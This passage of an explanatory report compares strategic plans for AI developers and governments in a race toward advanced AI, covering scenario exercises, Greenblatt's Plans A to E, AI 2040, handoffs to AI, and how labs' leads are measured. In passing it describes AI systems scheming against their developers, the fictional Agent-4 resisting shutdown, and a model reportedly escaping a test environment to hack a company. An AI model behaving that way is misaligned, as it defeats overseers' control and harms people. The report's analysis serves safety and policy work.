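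With these invented figures, the developer has to start work on the halt before it starts on the quick fallback, even though the halt is the last resort, because a halt takes so long to arrange. If the lead were shrinking twice as fast, the developer would have needed to start on the halt at a measured lead of 21 months, so at 18 months it would already be too late.

The comparison with water has limits. Droughts worsen over years, but a developer can lose its whole lead in a day if a rival steals its model. The developer would then have no gradual decline to warn it and could use only what it had already prepared. Unlike a lake, rivals can also learn the developer's triggers and change their behaviour in response.

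### Scenarios about AI

Forecasters usually begin with how often similar events have happened before. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that this is impossible for many questions about catastrophic AI because nothing similar enough has happened, and it proposes using scenarios instead. Several writers have produced such scenarios, for quite different purposes.

Holden Karnofsky asks what a developer should do if transformative AI arrives soon and works much like present systems, a method he calls nearcasting. He imagines a company called Magma that expects to be able to build such an AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy one, and it must weigh action risk against inaction risk.

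Two researchers who extended the exercise estimated Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI at 25 percent (range 10 to 50 percent) and 56 percent (range 42 to 78 percent). They had worked through the same story together, so a detailed scenario does not settle how well alignment methods will work. They also disagreed about how much doubling the work on reducing AI risk would change the risk, with estimates of about 3 percent and 0.4 percent in relative terms.

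The exercise turned up a branch that a developer might otherwise overlook. Suppose Magma has a 10 percent chance of building an AI that people could safely trust with the future, and a less careful rival has a 4 percent chance. Magma tests its finished system, and in more than half of cases the results lower its estimate of its own chance to below 4 percent. In those cases, it should prefer to let the rival try, even though Magma did more safety work. The researchers therefore suggest that companies agree beforehand to deploy whichever company's system turns out to be best aligned. Such an agreement would need tests that all the companies trust.

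Barnett and Scher also examine how one of their four futures might turn into another. They think today's light regulation will not last, because governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic importance. It could be replaced by either an American national project or an international halt. A standoff based on sabotage is hard to keep stable, because AI companies would need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets rival governments see what is going on.

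A government could use these transitions as the branch points of a conditional plan, but it would have to decide for itself what should trigger each one. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including how a national project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. A government that started such a project without an answer would have no agreed point at which to stop.

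Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures for competition between the United States and China. In the first, American policymakers tighten controls on chip exports and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, policymakers do not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns that such a close race would discourage safety testing and regulation.

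Anthropic uses the two futures to argue for particular policies, and they are better suited to that than to choosing a plan for each kind of rival. They combine two uncertainties, whether the United States acts and how close China gets, into a single contrast. This leaves out a future in which the controls are tight and China catches up anyway, when a developer relying on the controls would most need a second plan. It also leaves out a future in which the United States has a long lead but three American companies use it up by racing one another. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would hold back some of its competitors.

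Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction rather than a recommendation. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each point what was most likely to happen next, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, by autumn 2027 an American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that is secretly working against it. The company's researchers have suggestive evidence of this but no proof, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

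The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on, and AI systems take control from people. In the other, a committee of officials and executives votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and people remain in control. The rival is equally close in both endings, so comparing them shows what the authors think would follow from each decision in the same situation. This helps a developer choose an action for one branch, but not decide how its action should vary with the size of its lead.

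AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors that begin 2027 only one month behind, whereas the other companies in the original are three to nine months behind. Under this pressure the companies release products early, and one causes four deaths in a hospital. But a close competitor also serves as a backup. When evidence against Agent-4 leaks, the government can shut it down and transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor whose AI seems more trustworthy. The sequel can't isolate the effect of the shorter lead, however, because it also has Agent-4 resist being shut down and makes alignment slightly easier.

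### Testing one plan with a story

Once the branches have been found, the plan for each one still needs to be tested. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone involved would do better by acting differently. If nobody can write such a story, the plan is probably flawed. Having a plausible story meets only a minimum standard for considering the plan, and is not enough to justify adopting it.

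The group tried this on the proposal to make AI companies legally liable for harm. It considered the moment in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 with a rival two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but the group could not see how it would solve the problem the company faced at that point. Supporters can reply that liability was meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The group accepts that reply, so the disagreement becomes one about which future is more likely.

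The method also changed the group's own plan. In one scenario, the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI that outperforms the best programmers. While writing it, the group noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it. Someone who wrote only that the two countries should agree to a verified pause could easily have missed the need for that programme.

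The finished scenario is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group wrote it year by year to work through each step instead of relying on abstractions. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the text, the scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as its interests suggest. The scenario therefore tests whether the plan would survive self-interested rivals, but not whether an American government would adopt it or stick to it.

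Publication exposed other weaknesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he might regret having almost nothing important happen before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it would make an agreement more likely. A reader of the launch post noticed that the group had left out the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies, which has strong political appeal.

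Larsen (2026), who led the work on *AI 2040*, writes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked out a competing plan in nearly as much depth. He would like to see scenarios for an indefinite halt, for limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, for a single international AI project, and for plans that are worse than his own but easier to carry out. A developer in a bad race would need a plan of this last kind, but there is much less detailed work on that branch than on the hopeful one.

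### Does it improve decisions?

There is little evidence on whether scenario planning helps businesses. René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz surveyed 77 large companies and found, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, that formal efforts to look ahead helped companies notice and interpret change, influence others and learn. The survey can't show what the same companies would have done without those efforts. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 65 percent of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011, but that measures its popularity rather than its benefits.

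Exercises about AI have produced observations but no measured benefits. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI, and its organisers have reported on 43 games held over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold, and cybersecurity was often critical. The organisers believe the game taught players about these difficulties, but they had no comparison group, and players in a game don't risk their own revenue or their country's security. A developer can reasonably use such games to find moves it had not considered, but it shouldn't treat how often an outcome occurs in them as its real-world probability.

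A scenario's predictions are easier to check than its effect on the quality of decisions. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in August 2021, foresaw training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports, though he and his co-authors say it also got many things wrong. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but it is unknown whether anyone has made a better decision because of it.

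Detailed stories can mislead people about how likely events are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. The average answer was 0.14 percent. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the added detail made it easier to imagine. A scenario has far more than two events, so the whole story is much less likely to come true than any one of its steps, as with a plan that has many conditions.

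The AI Futures Project says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing it. It recommends writing many scenarios that start from different conditions, and favouring policies that would also work in other futures. It also argues that people who reason in the abstract are even more confused, but less visibly. That may be true of a plan's internal contradictions, which tend to surface when someone writes the plan out. But it gives little reason to think the scenario is likely, so a developer should estimate probabilities some other way.

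Authors can also choose futures that favour what they already wanted. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls such material practically marketing for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe powerful AI is imminent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also said in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Inviting rival scenarios protects against a biased choice of futures better than good intentions do. A company could go further by having people who oppose its plan write the scenarios used to test it.

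Scenario writers also tend to make everyone too sensible. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that national leaders often act from pride or on a whim, and that a public insult could change American AI policy more than any shift in the country's interests. The group had already accepted that actors sometimes fail to pursue their interests, provided the scenario's author gives an explicit reason. The objection implies that a conditional plan should include at least one future in which a rival speeds up for no good reason.

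Scenario planning does not commit a company to act, even if it chooses its scenarios well. A company could list the signs of a close and careless rival, observe every one of them and carry on as before, just as Shell's managers were free to set their scenarios aside in the 1980s. An if-then commitment is public, so outsiders can hold the company to it, but it can include conditions only for events the company has foreseen. A company that has promised to delay its own model may have promised nothing about what it will do if a rival steals that model. Its scenario planners might have thought of the theft, but the company would not be obliged to act on their scenario.

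## Matching the plan to the lead and to political will

Scenarios help a planner find the branches, but each branch also needs a plan that the people in charge would be willing to carry out. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will they need and how much time they leave for safety work. Political will here means how much speed, profit or power company executives or governments would give up to reduce the risk.

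### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans and a fifth situation, E, in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce that risk.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while capabilities grow slowly and under control |
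| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and spend it on focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the company's lead on safety, then make a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none set aside | Use limited computing power to reduce risk, get safety research out of AI models, and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
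| E | Almost nobody | Little or none set aside | Try to increase political will |

A handoff is the point at which a developer lets AI systems take over safety research and the main strategic decisions. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

Political will accounts for most of the time shown in the table. If a company is nine months ahead but its executives refuse to slow down, its safety team is in the position of Plan D. A government willing to act can extend a lead from months to years. The ten years in Plan A exist only because the main competitors slow down together, so they aren't a lead over anyone.

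No actor can choose freely among the five plans. A safety team can't arrange a treaty, so it has to watch what its company's executives will allow and prepare for that. The executives can choose between Plans C and D, but they need a government for B and several governments for A.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. The value of research aimed at one situation is the chance that the situation arises multiplied by how much the research would then lower the risk. Suppose a year of research would lower the risk by 2 percentage points in a situation with a 5 percent chance of arising, or by 1 point in a situation with a 40 percent chance. The expected reduction in risk is 0.1 points for the first and 0.4 points for the second. This reasoning can favour C and D even if A is much safer, but it leaves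 out work that changes which situation arises, such as persuading a government to act.

### The plans in AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. It labels its plans with his letters but changes what some of them mean, and it adds a Plan S. At its turning point, in 2029, a new American president has to choose among the plans.

Plan A is now a slowdown that the United States and China agree to and can each verify. Astral Codex Ten explains how this could work even if each government expects the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. China might agree because it has similar fears about AI and would benefit from an enforced tie in a race it is losing.

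Daniel Kokotajlo describes the rest of the deal in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Companies would publish nearly all of their AI research, letting outsiders check it and competitors catch up. New data centres would be built where the rival country could destroy them without starting a war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, so the race would not resume much faster than before. AI capabilities would reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and stay there while researchers worked on alignment. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

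Under Plan S, governments would stop the development of more capable AI indefinitely. Plan A's proponents are sympathetic to this and think it might be better than their own plan. They still prefer A because they expect a shutdown to break down eventually, perhaps within a decade or so. The race would then resume with less progress on alignment than under Plan A, because researchers would have had only weaker AI to study and to help them. The history of arms control gives this worry some support. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project is also more dangerous when everyone else has stopped, because it needs less progress to pull ahead. However, a halt is simpler to run, and regulators without much expertise are less likely to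 botch it. A government that expects an agreement to last for many decades, or alignment to take that long, should lean towards S.

Under Plan B, the United States tries to slow China down, by sabotage if necessary, and uses the extra lead to work on safety. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises a short story about this plan, in which the president merges the work of the main American companies into one project under presidential control. Other countries ask how they can verify what the project is doing and get no satisfactory answer. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand over control to the AI systems or to escalate towards war. The story's authors also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage without slowing its own AI development.

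In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead for safety. This differs from "C+", in which domestic regulation gains at least two months and nobody sabotages China. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety, and anything less is Plan E.

Hamamoto also reports the authors' numerical comparison. In the table, takeoff is the time from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, made the estimates of takeoff and outcomes, which assume that someone attempts the plan starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates.

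| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the company's lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
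| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Takeoff is only about a month longer under Plan C than under Plan D, but the chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. On these figures, much of Plan C's benefit must come from when the company slows down and how well it uses the time. Under every plan, a great future is much less likely than avoiding a takeover. One reason is that a few people might control all of the most capable AI, even if it does what they want. The AI Futures Project expects a race to concentrate power in this way if the companies manage to align their systems.

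### Which plan to try first

According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that a government could adopt Plan B, C or D from the start or keep it as a backup in case negotiations fail. By December 2026 his group had ranked its preferences. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He recommends turning to Plan B only if negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. The United States would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

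Lifland disagrees with Dario Amodei, who opposes a pause and, as Lifland reads him, thinks that slowing down in the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

Lifland's order sets two conditions for switching plans, so if talks fail but China is not racing, the United States can keep pausing and try again. The order also leaves the plan that is hardest to undo for last. A government that has paused can resume development, and one that has regulated its own companies can offer the same rules to other countries as a treaty. But a government that has sabotaged another country's data centres would struggle to persuade that country to accept its inspectors, so starting with Plan B may rule out Plan A.

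Lifland's estimates can show roughly when it is worth talking first. Suppose that after a pause and failed talks Plan B would work 45 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent if the government had started with it. If *d* is the chance of reaching a deal, talking first is better when

0.72 × *d* + 0.45 × (1 − *d*) > 0.50

which holds when *d* is above about 19 percent. If failed talks would reduce Plan B's chances to 40 percent, *d* has to be above about 31 percent. The authors' estimate that Plan A has a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening is not an estimate of *d*, because it includes the chance that the United States never makes a serious offer.

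The case for talking first therefore depends on how much of the lead a pause would use up. If the AI Futures Project is wrong that China would catch up more slowly during a pause, the United States could have no lead left after failed talks.

Preparing for Plan B might damage trust before anyone carries it out. The authors reply that armed forces would prepare ways to attack each other's AI projects under any plan, including Plan A. That is probably true, but China would find a public threat of sabotage harder to ignore than quiet military planning.

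The government also has to judge correctly why talks have failed. In the stories about Plans B, C and D, they fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. An American official could easily conclude that China was set on racing, when it had refused a deal it couldn't check. Before switching to Plan B, a government should find out whether its rival would accept a deal with inspections on both sides.

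### The course of a company under Plan C

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in an alignment roadmap that they call a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders would make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. They say the most likely result is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

The company first prepares, until AI systems make AI research and development about three times as fast. Greenblatt and Larsen think models before that point are too weak either to pose a major existential risk or to transform safety research.

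Next, the company tries to get as much useful safety research from its models as it can. By this time, a model may be capable enough to scheme, meaning that it secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The company therefore also limits what its models could do if they were misaligned.

The company stops making its AI more generally capable once its models could automate both AI research and continuing safety work if they were trustworthy, which is the minimum capability needed for a handoff. It then uses most of its lead for safety work. A pause at this stage produces more safety work than an earlier one because the models do more of the research. If they multiply the safety team's output by ten, a month's pause yields as much work as ten months without them. Making the models smarter before pausing would add less, since people could not check their work any faster,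 and the models would be more dangerous.

Once the company judges its models trustworthy enough, it hands over to them. It should still have some of its lead left at that point, because aligned AI may take longer to improve safely than a careless competitor's AI takes to improve unsafely. Suppose a careless company needs four months to get from this level to superintelligence, and doing it safely takes 30 percent longer. The leader must then begin at least 1.2 months before its competitor reaches the same level. A smaller lead could be enough if the leader's safety methods were easy enough for competitors to adopt, or if regulation stopped the competitors.

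Throughout, the company should also use its AI to make a better plan possible. It could develop technology for verifying a treaty, or demonstrate the risks to governments that don't yet take them seriously. If it cuts the time needed to set up inspections from two years to six months, Plan A may become possible.

The company changes course if it learns that its situation is different from what it assumed.

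| What the company learns | How its course changes |
|---|---|
| Its lead is much longer than expected | It can pause earlier as well, and still have time for the main pause |
| Rivals abroad advance mainly by copying its work | It goes only as fast as they could go without copying |
| Its safeguards may fail before its models are capable enough for a handoff | It considers pausing sooner, though Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some of this risk to save time for later |
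| It has strong evidence that more capable models would not scheme, but its preparations for a handoff are unfinished | It can go beyond the minimum capability before handing over |
| Its leaders will not stop training stronger models | The safety team waits for those models and uses them to finish the most basic preparations |

Poor security can be a reason to slow down, although the risk that a rival will steal the leader's work would normally seem to be a reason to hurry. Suppose American companies could reach the handoff level in one year, and Chinese companies would reach it at about the same time by copying them but would need three years alone. If the Americans also take three years, they gain two years for safety work and give up almost none of their lead. This works only if all the American companies slow down together, and it would fail if the Chinese companies needed less help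 than the Americans thought.

A safety team in the desperate position at the bottom of the table would prefer to pause at the minimum capability, as a cautious company would, but it can't. The stronger models will exist anyway, so the team's best remaining option may be to use them for safety research before the company loses control.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than their plan. They think companies will probably pass the point where they should have paused, then gradually hand the work over to AIs without deciding to, as people become too slow to follow it. A company that wants to avoid this has to measure how close its models are to the handoff level and decide beforehand who can order the pause. If a handoff looks too dangerous, it could try to create digital copies of human brains that think at the speed of AI. Greenblatt and Larsen consider that almost hopeless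 under Plan C, because it would probably take years.

### Clymer's plan for Magma

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is a plan for a fictional company called Magma, the same name as the company in Karnofsky's exercise. Clymer's Magma is within a few months of the frontier and cares only about preventing AI or a small group of people from taking over. Clymer assumed at the start of 2025 that AI would be able to automate AI research within three years.

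Clymer thinks that until AI makes software research about three times as fast, Magma should improve its models at nearly full speed and reject any safety measure that slows it by more than about 5 percent. He admits that this sounds reckless, but argues that models at this stage are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe and that competitors would not slow down just because Magma did. Speed also gives Magma more money and influence, better AI assistants and more convincing demonstrations of danger.

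Magma spends most of its safety budget during this period on preparing for later models. It warns the public and governments about the risks, gets ready to use AI for safety research, and works on security strong enough to resist a hostile state. Work on some security measures must start early because they involve changes to chip design.

After the threefold speed-up, Magma steers towards one of three outcomes. It can automate its own research and hand over to AI, join other developers in a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or slow down alone and let competitors overtake it. Clymer prefers the coordinated pause if Magma can get it. The choice depends partly on how willing other developers are to cooperate and on whether slowing down would make Magma's warnings more credible.

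This plan has a lot in common with Plan C. In both, the company prepares until AI speeds up research about threefold, and saves most of its slowdown for later, when AI can help with the safety work. The AI that takes over the research must be at least as trustworthy as the people it replaces and as good at the work, but it doesn't have to be superintelligent. But Greenblatt and Larsen name a default point for pausing, while Clymer says it is hard to answer when and whether to slow down after the speed-up. Magma's managers would therefore have more freedom both to respond to events and to keep racing.

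Clymer's advice to move fast early on seems to conflict with Lifland's call to pause as soon as possible. Part of the difference is that Lifland is advising a government and Clymer a single company. The date also matters, because both of Clymer's reasons for haste have weakened since early 2025. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company (discussed by 80,000 Hours), and many employees of the leading companies have since asked for an international slowdown. A company following Clymer's reasoning should now be less confident that moving fast does little harm.

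Any plan addressed to "the responsible company" is also risky, because several companies near the frontier probably think the description fits them. If they all race until AI speeds up research threefold, each will reach that point with little lead over the others.

### Letting a competitor overtake

A company that lets its competitors pass it can move its staff and computing power from capability work to safety. It also takes some pressure off the new leader. By giving up something valuable, the company shows governments and competitors that its warnings are sincere. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* calls this strategy "self-destruction" and credits Greenblatt with an earlier name, "self-immolation".

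The obvious objection to a company giving up its lead is that a less careful company will then build the most dangerous AI. In the example at the start, going ahead carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and leaving the field to a competitor carried a 40 percent risk. Suppose giving up the lead might prompt governments to arrange a pause for everyone, which would lower the risk to 10 percent. The company should then give up its lead only if the chance of a pause is above about 67 percent. If it can also give the competitor safety methods that lower the competitor's risk to 30 percent, the chance of a pause only needs to be above 50 percent. If those methods lower the competitor's risk below 20 percent, giving up the lead is safer even if no government reacts.

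Much therefore depends on whether competitors would use what the company gave them. Greenblatt and Larsen say competitors may well not, but warn that a company has a selfish reason to believe this. They think chief executives would almost certainly reject the option, but find it quite plausible that people will later see it as the obviously right choice. A company that takes this possibility seriously could decide, while it still has a comfortable lead, what evidence about its own AI would make it step aside.

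### Criticisms of the plans

All of the percentages are judgements. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise figures, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Larsen says his group is still very uncertain about the best strategy. The *AI 2040* team worked together for months and still disagrees widely about Plan C. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover under that plan at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and a fourth author at about 50 percent, and Greenblatt at about 20 percent.

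These differences affect where people should put their effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 45 percent under Plan D and 20 percent under Plan C, so moving from D to C would remove 25 points of risk, and even a perfect Plan A could remove only the other 20. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 90 percent under D and 70 percent under C. Moving from D to C would remove 20 points, and moving from C to A would remove at least 40 more, since all the authors put the risk under A at 30 percent or less. The comparison is rough because the authors defined the plans slightly differently for each estimate. Still, someone who thinks a few months of safety work will probably be enough has good reason to concentrate on companies, and someone who thinks it won't be enough has good reason to concentrate on a treaty.

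Planning for C may also weaken the push for A. An executive who has a respectable plan for using a six-month lead can tell the government that no treaty is necessary, and researchers who prepare that plan are not working on verification. On Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from D to A prevents 0.47 points of takeover risk, while shifting it from D to C prevents 0.15. Work on A therefore reduces risk more for the same effort, unless raising A's probability is more than about three times as hard as raising C's.

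That comparison is less favourable to A for people who have no influence over governments. A safety researcher at an AI company may be able to change how the company uses its lead but have almost no effect on relations with China. Some of the work, such as better security and research into whether models are scheming, serves both plans. The authors also consider a race the most likely path and Plan A one of the least likely, which is a further reason to prepare for C and D. A company that prepares for C can still say publicly that it regards C as a bad plan and would prefer a treaty, which would make its preparations harder to use as an argument against one.

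Many critics think the cooperation in Plan A is unrealistic. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects their objections. Bryce Nyeggen calls the plan "pure fantasy" and says it glosses over relations between the United States and China. Another critic thinks China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that kept the United States ahead, and a third adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If the last two are right, there is no deal that both countries would sign. Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially if Canada was chosen because it was an easy target for the United States.

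Mowshowitz agrees that a deal would be difficult, and he doesn't endorse Plan A as written. But he argues that very large gains from an agreement tend to produce one, and that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing. The lockdowns and cash payments of the COVID-19 pandemic would also have seemed absurd a few months earlier. These examples show that governments sometimes do things that recently looked impossible, but not how often, and the authors' odds for Plan A suggest they think it probably won't happen here.

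Astral Codex Ten argues that a plan can be ready for a crisis even if nobody would adopt it today, and that voters can use it as a minimum standard for judging what politicians propose instead. Even a plan that is unlikely to be carried out in full can be useful if parts of it work. Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves, and that a poor version of Plan A could develop into a better one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people using AI to solve alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, but he considers Plan A worth trying mainly if governments would recognise that evidence and stop.

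Other critics don't expect superintelligence any time soon. Mowshowitz accepts that if they are right, Plan A would sacrifice a lot for little benefit. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether the sceptics or those worried about AI are right, and suggests a conditional agreement between them. Both sides would name in advance the events that would show AI had become dangerous or disruptive enough, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an extraordinarily severe pandemic. If enough of these events occurred within a set period, everyone would become much more open to a slowdown. Both sides could agree to this because each expects to be right about whether the events will happen.

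Mowshowitz would welcome such a bargain but asks who would make it and why anyone would honour it, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines for AI. The events Buterin gives as examples might also come too late. A misaligned system that was hiding its intentions would have no reason to cause mass unemployment or a pandemic before it was ready to take over, and by then a slowdown might no longer be possible.

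## Observing rivals' capabilities and caution

A company following Plan C has to know how many months ahead it is, and a government considering Plan B has to know whether China is set on racing. Outsiders can test a rival's capabilities because companies sell access to their models, but different tests imply very different leads. Caution is harder to observe because it consists mostly of things a company decides not to do.

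### Measuring a lead

Evaluators give a model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and record how many it solves. To compare models across many benchmarks, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published by the standards agency that houses the centre, gives the formula. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

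*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results together, then rescales them so that 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. In April 2026 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI converts points into months by plotting each country's best scores against release dates, and it put DeepSeek about eight months behind.

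Other reports describe the two countries as nearly equal. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a 2.7 percent gap between their best models, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap of a few percent can accompany a lag of many months, because scores bunch together once models solve nearly every problem on a test. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's model by 99 percent to 96 on one mathematics contest, but by 78 to 44 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

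Even a gap stated in months can mean two things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the laggard's present capabilities, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's present capabilities. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap. A developer deciding how long it can pause needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast.

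In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. scaling01 estimated that it was about five months behind in the backward-looking sense, but that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, until about March 2027. That date was 11 months after the announcement and a little under eight months after the estimate. A company that assumed it had only five months for safety work would have given up nearly three months it could have used.

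Some analysts compare developers' computing power instead of testing their models. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), he estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. On those figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so a rival with far fewer chips can still be uncomfortably close.

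Companies also conceal chips, and a count of legal sales to China would not include chips diverted there illegally or chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Anthropic points to federal charges against three people accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and to press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

### Where the companies stand

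Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 154, 152 and 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, Google was nearly two months ahead of OpenAI and three and a half months ahead of Anthropic. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain.

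The order didn't last. By July 2026, scaling01 credited Anthropic's Fable 5 with a score of 160 and judged that Google had fallen behind the best Chinese companies on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model third in the world, so a developer that had stopped watching Google in July would have been wrong to do so.

The gap between the United States and China is wider, but estimates of it vary more. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated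 that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and it judges in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this gap has broadly held since.

| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| NIST: DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI: Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI: open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
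| scaling01: Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, July 2026 | About 5 months |
| scaling01: Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, July 2026 | About 1.5 months |
| UK AISI: open-weight models at hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

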